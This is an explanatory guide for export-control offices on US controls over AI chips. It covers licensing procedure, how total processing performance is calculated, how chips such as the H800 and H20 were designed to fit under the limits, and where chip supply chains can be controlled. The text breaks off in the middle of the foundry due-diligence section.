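# What export-control offices need to know about AI chips, computing power and model developers

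## What an export-control office decides and which facts each decision needs

Export controls are legal limits on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, where they may go and who may receive them. Governments apply them to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to restrict China's access to AI chips, the processors firms use to train and run AI models, and to the machines that make these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the US dual-use rules, known as the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Some partner governments have adopted similar but not identical chip rules, and others have adopted none. US firms complained about these differences in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the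 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

An export-control office repeatedly sets technical limits, grants or refuses licences, chooses cases to investigate and revises its own rules. Private firms hold most of the facts it needs for these decisions, and some of those firms would lose sales by sharing them.

### Lists, licences and limits

Controls start from the Commerce Control List, which sorts items into ten categories of five groups each and gives every entry a code. AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers that contain them fall under 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), the number BIS uses to rate a chip's computing power.

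A chip on the list does not always need a licence. That depends on three further things:

- **Destination.** A licence requirement can cover every shipment to a country. For AI chips it covers, among others, Country Group D:5, the countries under US arms embargo, which include China.
- **End user.** BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign firms and people who face extra licence requirements. Ownership counts as well. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary elsewhere. Officials disputed whether the rules had ever left a gap there, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
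- **End use.** The October 2022 rule required a licence for items meant for supercomputers in China, whoever owned them. Limits of this kind also reach ordinary commercial goods. In testimony to Congress, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) described licence requirements on many such goods when the exporter knows that they are for a Chinese military use or user.

Exports that require a licence can still go ahead if the licence is granted, and the policy for reviewing applications matters as much as the requirement itself. Under a "presumption of denial", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is expected to refuse, and the applicant has to overcome that expectation. Case-by-case review starts without it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips in the same class as Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, from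 presumed denial to case-by-case review for China.

The conditions attached to that change show how much an office may need to know to decide on a single licence. According to the Federal Register, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. The exports must not take capacity away from chips for American users at foundries, the factories that make chips to other firms' designs. The buyer must screen its own customers so that no barred party uses the chips over a network. Only the chip designer knows the sales figures, and the foundry knows its own capacity best. BIS is least able to check the promise to screen customers, because it concerns the future conduct of a firm in China.

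### How one application travels

Suppose a US chip designer wants to sell 10,000 AI chips to a cloud company headquartered in Malaysia, a destination for which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence since November 2026. *Part 750* of BIS's Export Administration Regulations sets out the steps for processing the licence application and a deadline for each.

1. The designer files the application electronically, and the clock starts when BIS registers it.
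2. Within 9 days BIS checks the classification of the chips and asks for missing papers. It then decides the case itself, returns the application because no licence is necessary, or refers it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy.
3. Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A recommendation to deny must cite a basis in statute and regulation. BIS treats silence as no objection.
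4. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, an interagency body with a Commerce official in the chair. The chair decides within 14 days.
5. A department that still objects has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority within 11 days. It then has 5 days to go to the Export Administration Review Board under the Secretary of Commerce, which has another 11, and a last 5 days to appeal to the President.

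These periods add up to 90 days, the overall limit for resolving an application or sending it to the President. The wait can be longer because the limit excludes time BIS spends on pre-licence checks, waiting for the applicant's answers, or consulting foreign governments under some agreements. In a pre-licence check, BIS establishes who the recipient is and whether its statements are accurate. If the buyer or its government blocks the check, BIS takes that into account in the decision.

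BIS relies on what applicants tell it when it grants licences. A false or misleading statement voids the licence from the day of issue, which gives exporters a reason to be careful but does not help BIS identify which statements are false.

The Defense Department concentrates on items controlled for national security and regional stability. State covers both of those, along with proliferation, terrorism, human rights-related crime controls and sanctions. Energy's main concern is nuclear proliferation. AI-chip controls rest largely on regional stability, so they formally concern Defense and State most, but GAO found that BIS had also drawn on Energy's semiconductor specialists when drafting the chip rules.

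The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) does this work for the Pentagon. Its licensing staff receive every dual-use application that Commerce refers to Defense and send back the department's answer, according to DTSA's *Export Control Directorate* page. They include a technical desk for semiconductors and cyber, land and sea systems. An archived page, DTSA's *Defense Technology Security Reviews*, lists what reviewers weigh: the technology itself, the consistency of the technical data, the deal's details, whether the item suits its stated purpose, whether the end user is genuine, and the risk to national security. Engineers help most in judging whether the item suits its stated purpose. If a small video-game studio applied for 10,000 chips built for training large models, a reviewer could doubt the stated purpose before anyone had traced the studio's owners. DTSA also argues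 the Pentagon's side in the appeal bodies, according to its *Export Control Directorate RIO Division*.

Reviewers in this process depend on the file they receive, which GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found was often incomplete. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the departments review them in a classified one that Defense runs. BIS's reports on the reliability of foreign parties are on a third, classified site that few reviewers can access. Energy officials told GAO that they did not always know such a report existed. Some reviewers had recommended denial only to trigger the dispute procedure, where more information came out. Defense officials also identified seven licences from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed. They found out by chance while searching old cases for precedents. BIS acknowledged five of the seven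 and said that the conditions had been redundant or had not applied to the transaction. BIS may well be right, but reviewers could not rely on the final licence matching what they had approved.

### What an exporter has to know

Many end-user and end-use limits apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden user or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772* defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will arise. Investigators may infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids them, so a seller who declines to ask an obvious question may still be found to have "knowledge".

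In *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a lower standard for "knowledge" that would have replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not" and added a reasonable-person standard. The current definition contains neither change, but enforcement has shifted. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution with BIS and the Justice Department over sales to China. According to Carlson's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), the BIS part of the case depended on what the firm had reason to know, beyond what it actually knew. Carlson reads the case as an escalation that BIS guidance had foreshadowed for a year.

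Under this standard, an export-control office needs evidence of what a firm's files contained and what its employees knew to win a case, and that is harder to get than a shipping record. But the office can also change what firms know. BIS publishes "red flags", warning signs in a transaction that an exporter must resolve before shipping, and added eight in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Once a red flag is published, an exporter who ships without resolving it will find it hard to plead ignorance.

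### Chips made outside the United States

Factories abroad, above all in Taiwan, make most advanced AI chips, and many of these chips never pass through an American port. US rules cover them through the foreign-direct product rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made AI chip can fall under the EAR in two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as a design program. Or it may come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, which can be a testing machine, is itself the direct product of US technology or software. The second test is very wide because a single machine can bring a factory's whole output of listed chips under the EAR.

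A chip that falls under the EAR does not automatically need a licence. The seller still has to check the destination, end user and end use, as with a US-made chip. The advanced-computing version of the rule once covered foreign-made chips only if they were going to listed countries, or to firms anywhere whose ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. It now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in its latest rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS can legally require a licence for a sale from Taiwan to Thailand, but US customs officers will not see the shipment, and the records belong to foreign companies.

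### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first AI-chip controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them in October 2023. In December 2024 it extended them to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and added further foreign direct product rules. In January 2025 it required foundries to check their customers and issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that it announced in May 2025 it would not enforce. In January 2026 it eased controls on H200-class chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion (the movement of goods to forbidden places, users or uses). It also limited, for the first time, the supply of large amounts of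 computing power to Chinese-owned firms through foreign data centres.

### The decisions and their facts

| Decision | Facts it needs | Who holds them | How long they stay good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set a technical limit | Performance of current and planned chips; which uses require it; what foreign makers can supply | Chip designers, foundries, government laboratories, rival makers abroad | About one product generation, a year or two |
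| Whom to license | The buyer's ultimate parent, stated purpose and own customers; whether the quantity fits the purpose | Exporter, buyer, company registries, intelligence agencies | Ownership: until the next takeover. Purpose: until the next contract |
| What to investigate | Serial numbers, resales, shipping routes, where the chips are now | Server makers, distributors, freight forwarders, customs, data-centre operators | Days or weeks once goods are moving |
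| Whether approved users keep to their terms | Who rents the chips, how many, and for what work | Cloud companies and their tenants | Hours to months, depending on the rental |
| When to revise a rule | New chips designed to fit under the limit; foreign output; actual deliveries; costs to exporters | Chip designers, foreign makers, exporters, BIS licence files | Months |

No regulation assigns a shelf life to these facts. The intervals are rough estimates based on what has to happen before each fact changes.

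The history of the chip limits gives some support to the first and last of them. To set the 2022 limits, BIS consulted the Energy Department, other agencies, companies and an advisory committee with industry members. BIS and an industry association both told GAO that companies then designed new chips that performed slightly below the thresholds. BIS released its revision one year and ten days after the original rule. The firms that advise on a limit are thus often the ones that will design chips to get around it, and they know about their next product long before the office does.

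Decisions about rules are also sometimes made outside the office. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November 2026 rule. What BIS licensing officers learn in their daily work then has to reach officials elsewhere who may never have handled an application.

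An office's own licensing records are not enough to estimate how much computing power a country has. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). An estimate of China's computing power that counts all these chips could therefore be too high by the entire amount.

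### Where, who and for what

After chips leave the exporter, an office may want to know where they are, who uses them, and for what. A method that answers one of these questions may not answer the others, though people often group all three as "end-use checks".

An inspector who visits the Malaysian cloud company's data centre and counts 10,000 chips with the right serial numbers has established where they are, which rules out smuggling to China as of that day. The count does not show who is using the chips, because customers can rent them over a network from anywhere. For years, who used them hardly mattered in law. BIS had taken the view since 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the November 2026 rule, the company now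 needs to know each large customer's ultimate parent, which means checking contracts, payment records and ownership registers.

A customer's name still does not show what the chips are used for. The same rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or posts for social media users. A Chinese-owned retailer could therefore rent chips without a licence to run its shop's recommender system, but would need a licence to use the same chips in the same building to train a large language model above a certain volume. To tell these uses apart, the cloud company has to trust the customer's description or look at the work the chips are doing, which would intrude on the privacy that customers are partly paying for.

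Physical checks are scarce. GAO reports 1,509 end-use checks in 2023, including checks before and after shipment for all kinds of goods, compared with 37,943 licence applications processed. That is roughly one check for every 25 applications.

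## Setting a technical limit on chips

BIS can inspect only a small share of the goods it licenses, so it matters a great deal which chips need a licence. BIS defines those chips by numerical limits. To set the limits, it has to know which properties of a chip matter for AI, how to measure them, and which ones a designer could reduce without making the chip much less useful.

Four properties of a chip matter most for a technical limit. An AI chip mostly multiplies numbers and adds up the results, and its arithmetic speed is how fast it can do this. Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can read those numbers from the memory beside it. Large models run on many chips at once, so the speed of the links between chips also matters. If the memory or the links are too slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. The fourth property, performance per unit of silicon area, matters little to buyers, but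 it helps BIS restrict small chips that would be powerful in large numbers.

### Calculating total processing performance

The main limit uses TPP, which measures arithmetic speed alone. The current definition comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the TOPS or teraflops figure on the data sheet. Bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. A chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length puts both on the same scale.

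If a chip gives different results at different bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters must also use the rate for "dense" calculations, not the rate with "sparsity" that makers often advertise. Sparsity is a shortcut that skips some of the zeros and doubles the figure.

For Nvidia's H100, the calculation runs as follows:

1. On the H100 data sheet, Nvidia lists 3,958 teraflops for 8-bit arithmetic, with sparsity.
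2. Without sparsity the rate is half that, or 1,979 teraflops.
3. 1,979 × 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832.

The 16-bit figures give the same answer. The chip's throughput is 1,979 teraflops with sparsity and 989.5 without, and 989.5 times 16 is 15,832. Someone who missed the footnote about sparsity would multiply 1,979 by 16 and get 31,664.

Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100, has a published 8-bit rate of 4,500 teraflops without sparsity. Its TPP is therefore 36,000, or 2.3 times that of the H100. The B200 can also do 4-bit arithmetic at 9,000 teraflops, which gives the same TPP.

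An official can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) in a minute from public documents, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the highest processing rate the maker advertises. The 2022 version was harder to apply, and exporters complained that it could be calculated in several ways. TPP is a theoretical peak, so it doesn't include the time a chip spends waiting for data.

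### The A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it met both of two thresholds: a score of at least 4,800 on the forerunner of TPP, and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia cut the links to 400 GB/s, kept the arithmetic speed the same, and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It then made the same change to the H100 to produce the H800. Exporters could ship the H800 to China without a licence, even though its arithmetic speed was more than three times the rule's threshold.

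Slower links make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but the link limit did not stop the Chinese developer DeepSeek from training a leading model. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in April 2025 that DeepSeek had reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. Nvidia had announced the H800 in March 2023, and the US government ordered it to stop exports on 23 October, about seven months later. IFP argues, perhaps rightly, that Chinese firms would have moved faster with unrestricted chips.

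In the 2023 revision BIS dropped the test for links, so a TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself. It explained that chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It also tried to block the next workaround, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips, by adding a measure called performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

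A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in modern processors, count towards the area. This stops a designer from lowering the density by adding cheap silicon made with older technology.

If a designer split an H100, whose die measures 814 square millimetres, into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800. But each would still have the H100's density of about 19, and the rule puts any data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more in the strictest class. Splitting the H100 into ten would avoid that class, because each chip's TPP would be just below 1,600. The buyer would then need ten times as many chips and a great deal of wiring to connect them.

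### The H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. Its 8-bit rate of 296 TOPS gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold for one of the lesser controls. Another control applies to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 3.2. To stay below that density, the H20 needed more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. It reportedly used the same large die as the H100, which gives it a density of about 2.9.

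The new limits worked on arithmetic performance. Nvidia had to use as much silicon as in an H100 to make a chip with 15% of the H100's TPP. But the rule didn't limit memory bandwidth and no longer limited the speed of links between chips, and Nvidia made both as fast as the H100's or faster.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Links (GB/s) | Position under the chip limits for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
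| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Controlled since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit; controlled since 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 900 | Controlled since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 400 | Under the 2022 link limit; controlled since 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | Under the 2023 TPP and density limits |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Controlled |

By April 2025 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, which IFP put at about 1.3 million chips. IFP argued that the sales were probably illegal under a different rule, which bans supplying chips for supercomputers in China. The ban covers systems with 200 petaflops or more of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would reach that, using the chip's rate in TF32, a format that shortens the numbers before multiplying them. At the ordinary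 32-bit rate, it would take about 4,500. With either rate, the three firms would have had to spread their chips over hundreds of small clusters to stay legal.

Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it to obtain licences for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. BIS had thus begun to control memory bandwidth, but it did so through a letter to one company and did not publish a threshold.

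### Was the H20 faster than the H100?

IFP's case depended heavily on the claim that the H20 was 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference (running a trained model). IFP took the figure from a November 2023 article by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, published before the H20 was on sale, so it was an estimate from specifications rather than a measurement of chips in use. The estimate was probably based on memory bandwidth, which is 4.0 terabytes per second on the H20, 19% higher than the H100's 3.35.

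Memory bandwidth matters so much because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all the weights 57 times a second and an H100 48 times, so a single user would get at most 57 tokens a second from the H20 and 48 from the H100. The H100's faster arithmetic doesn't help here, because the arithmetic takes far less time than the reading.

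Commercial services, however, answer many users at once. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to every user's next token, so the reading stays constant while the arithmetic grows. At the published peak rates, arithmetic starts to limit speed at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. The H100 is faster from roughly 44 users upwards. It also processes the user's prompt up to 6.7 times faster, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. These estimates leave out the rereading of each user's conversation so far, which favours the H20 because long conversations use a lot of memory bandwidth.

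The 20% figure is therefore plausible for light loads and long conversations, but wrong as a general ranking. It still supports IFP's main point. The 1.3 million H20s on order were equal to about 200,000 H100s by TPP and about 1.6 million by memory bandwidth. Their value to the buyers lay somewhere between the two and depended on how the buyers planned to use them, which BIS could not learn from a data sheet.

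### Why running models matters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed its early limits around AI training. In 2023 it said the new limits were meant to ensure that it controlled chips for AI training. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) still justified chip controls by the large clusters that developers need to train advanced models. On this view, a chip that was good only at inference was a fairly harmless commercial product.

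IFP gives several reasons why this view no longer holds. Developers now use existing models to write training data for new ones. They also rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so a good inference chip is also useful for training. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, models have also given better answers when they work on a problem for longer, which uses more computing power per question.

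A simpler military reason is that an intelligence agency may already have a capable model, perhaps one anybody can download, and need chips only to run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security named the "training or running" of advanced models as its concern in the November 2026 rule.

### The limits in late 2026

The thresholds for whether a chip falls under 3A090, the AI-chip entry on the control list, date from October 2023. Morrison Foerster's list of what the November 2026 rule changed does not include them. In January 2026 BIS added another threshold to determine how it reviews export applications for China.

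| Line | TPP | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | None |
| 3A090.a, dense chips | 1,600 or more | Performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 to under 4,800 | Performance density of 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, smaller chips | 1,600 or more | Performance density of 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| Case-by-case review for China | Under 21,000 | Memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s |

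3A090 does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres. BIS added this exclusion so that ordinary consumer chips would not become controlled as they got faster. The 2023 rule created a lighter procedure for data-centre chips in 3A090.b and for consumer chips at 4,800 or above. The exporter notified BIS before shipping to China, and BIS and the other agencies had 25 days to object.

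BIS also uses TPP to add up many chips, as in the limit of 12,000,000 on remote access, which is about 758 H100s.

The January limits are just above the specifications of products that were already on sale. AMD's MI325X, which the Bureau of Industry and Security named as an example, has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits.

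This limit was the first figure BIS published for a chip's memory bandwidth. The limit covers all traffic between the processor and its working memory, wherever the memory sits, except traffic already counted as part of the chip's links. The links have no separate limit, so a designer could in principle move some memory to the far end of a link and stay under 6,500. BIS could notice this, because applicants must also report link speed, memory capacity and peak power, and explain any change in the specifications since launch.

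Memory bandwidth still does not affect whether a chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,500 and faster memory than any product on the market would fall outside both. To stop its export, BIS would have to send the maker a letter, as it did with the H20, or have evidence of a forbidden user or use. IFP had proposed closing this gap either by making memory bandwidth a test for control or by controlling any data-centre chip packaged with the kinds of high-bandwidth memory that BIS already restricts when sold separately. The first option would be easier to adjust as chips change, while the second would let BIS reuse existing definitions.

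### What BIS needs to revise a limit

A fixed limit gets stricter as chips improve, so regulators have to revise it to keep up with the industry. The limit of 4,800 was 96% of the A100's score when BIS chose it, but is only 13% of the B200's. The method of measurement can also go out of date. Until 2006 the United States rated computers by a formula called composite theoretical performance. The government replaced that formula after four departments concluded that it no longer separated cheap commodity systems from the specialised machines that mattered for national security, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

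BIS most urgently needs to learn about chipmakers' product plans, since news of the H20 came out within weeks of the 2023 rule. Its main formal channel is its technical advisory committees, and BIS says it worked with them extensively on the 2023 thresholds. One company told BIS that the government does not fully understand much of the commercial supply chain, and BIS did not dispute this.

BIS also needs benchmarks that measure how fast chips run real models. The independent laboratories that test chips under the January 2026 rule do not measure this. They check only that a chip's specifications are no higher than the exporter stated. A useful benchmark would run the same models on both the restricted chip and the permitted one, with short and long prompts and with few and many users. A test at only one load could have shown either the H20 or the H100 to be faster, depending on the load.

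Prices are easier to get and can show that a measure was badly chosen. IFP estimates that Chinese firms were paying about $12,000 for each H20, which has 15% of an H100's TPP, so they were evidently paying for something other than TPP. The price alone does not show what that was, and it could partly reflect a shortage of better chips, but it is a reason to re-examine the measure.

Consulting on a technical limit takes time and can reveal the plan early. BIS told companies that a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. The plan to control high-bandwidth memory later leaked almost six months before the December 2024 rule, and Huawei bought a year's supply, according to IFP. BIS therefore tends to put rules into force first and take comments afterwards. The 2022 rule drew 43 responses, many about unclear wording or the cost of compliance.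 BIS made several of the requested corrections, but only a year later.

After the 2023 revision, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* relayed press reports that BIS would update the rules at least once a year. BIS has issued new chip rules every year since, but they have mostly changed which countries, buyers and uses the controls cover.

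### Lost sales and foreign substitutes

Chip firms argue that a tight limit loses them sales and helps their competitors. After the 2022 rule, a member of Congress raised this with BIS on behalf of a constituent, warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only the United States applies and would keep them as narrow as it could. The firms' longer-term argument is that sales in China help pay for research, and that engineers who write software for Nvidia's chips are slow to move to another maker's, so those who have to switch to Huawei may not come back.

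IFP answers that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so factory capacity not used for H20s would go to chips for American and allied buyers. This is a good response to concerns about short-term revenue, at least for chips not yet built, but it does not address the risk that Chinese customers get used to Huawei's products.

The seriousness of that risk depends on what Huawei can supply. US regulations contain a test for this, called foreign availability, under which a control is ineffective if a comparable item is available from a non-US source in sufficient quantity. In April 2025 IFP judged that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, did not meet this test. The chip reportedly had about 60% of the H100's inference performance, and Huawei had parts for only about a million 910Cs. Many of those parts were foreign-made and came from a stockpile that Huawei could no longer legally replace.

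Those figures are more than a year and a half old, and a stockpile is weak evidence of what Huawei's suppliers can make today. The 879,000 chips approved for China but listed as not shipped also suggest that a looser limit does not guarantee that sales will return. To weigh the industry's argument, BIS would need current numbers for Huawei's output, the share of its chips that work, and its memory supply. It would also need to know what Chinese developers choose when they are free to buy either make.

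## Mapping how AI chips are made and where production can be controlled

Huawei depends on the same five steps as any other AI chip maker: designing the chip, fabricating the processor, making its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging the two together and building servers. An export-control office can intervene at each step, but a control works only as long as buyers cannot get the same thing elsewhere.

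### One chip from design to server

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, go through the steps in this order:

1. Nvidia designs the chip with specialised software and sends the design file to TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry.
2. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers, each of which holds dozens of dies. A die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia uses two per chip.
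3. A memory maker stacks thin memory dies on top of one another to make HBM. A Blackwell chip uses eight such stacks.
4. TSMC mounts the processor dies and the HBM side by side on an interposer, a piece of silicon with very dense wiring, and seals everything into one package.
5. An assembler builds the packages into servers. Nvidia's main rack system links 72 of them.

| Step | Main suppliers in 2026 | Main Chinese suppliers | What an office needs to know |
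|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom (US); software from Synopsys and Cadence (US) and Siemens (Germany) | Huawei, Cambricon | Planned chips; the designer's owners and customers |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US) well behind | SMIC, Huawei's own plants | Wafers per month, yield, who places orders; machines installed, spare parts, service visits |
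| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT | Stacks per month, customers, stockpiles |
| Packaging | TSMC and ASE (Taiwan), Amkor (US) | JCET, Tongfu | What goes into each package, how many packages fail, bonding machines |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (US) | Huawei, Inspur | Serial numbers, quantities, first buyers |

Controls on design are probably the easiest to get around. Chinese firms already design capable AI chips, and people can copy design software. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) argues that restricting this software pushes China to build its own and so undermines US technological leadership.

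Fabrication is much harder to replace. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that the most advanced plants use to print the finest circuits. China cannot buy them, and the research organisation Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has to use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Huawei processor, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

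These handicaps make Chinese chips weaker and more expensive, but they no longer limit how many China can make by much. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Making Huawei's Ascend AI chips would take at most 20,000 wafers a month in the study's baseline forecast.

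High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is currently the tightest limit. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has only begun to produce it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, so HBM controls matter most in the next two years. The controls also depend on South Korea, where two of the three big makers are based. BIS announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so those shipments were enough for about 875,000 chips, more than Huawei made in all of 2025.

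A control on packaging would slow China down but not stop it. JCET and Tongfu are adding capacity for the stacking work that HBM requires, and they can run older bonding machines more slowly in place of the restricted ones. An office should still follow packaging closely. Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain has to come from bigger dies and more dies per package. Each failed package also wastes all the good dies and memory inside it, so Huawei's packaging failure rate would be one of the most useful numbers to have.

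Controls are weakest at server assembly, because firms in many countries can do it. Huawei, for example, already links 384 of its own chips in a single system. Assemblers' records of serial numbers and buyers are more useful than a control on assembly, mainly for tracing chips after sale.

### The TSMC dies in Huawei's chips

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. Huawei nevertheless obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. The dies came through an intermediary, which press reports in late 2024 identified as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei.

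The dies measure about 665 square millimetres, so a standard wafer has room for roughly 80. Even if every die had worked, TSMC would have had to process about 36,000 wafers. TSMC knew how many wafers the customer had ordered, the manufacturing process and the size of the dies, but it did not know who would put them into a finished product.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two dies each. These chips needed at most about 2.2 million dies in total. Leaving aside losses in packaging, the dies Huawei had from TSMC could alone have supplied every Ascend chip it shipped in those two years. Because SMIC made some of the dies, Huawei still had some TSMC dies left for 2026.

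BIS had tried to help foundries spot such orders by telling them, from October 2023, to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a red flag, whatever the customer said about it. BIS later acknowledged several gaps in this guidance. Chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control limits. A customer could order bare dies and have another firm package them, so the foundry never saw the final product. Some contracts also prohibited the foundry from analysing the design file, and a chip's speed is hard to work out even from the file.

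### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reversed the starting point. Foundries and packagers must now presume that any logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, or with non-planar transistors, falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. This covers a huge number of ordinary chips, including those in phones. Unless the firm can overcome the presumption, it must follow all the rules for the most powerful AI chips. The January 2025 text gave it three ways to do so:

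- **A trusted designer.** BIS published a list of 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others could count as "authorised" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US partners, had no ties of location or ultimate parent to Macau or a D:5 country, and agreed to supply information about themselves. Since 13 April 2026 they must also have applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after they apply.
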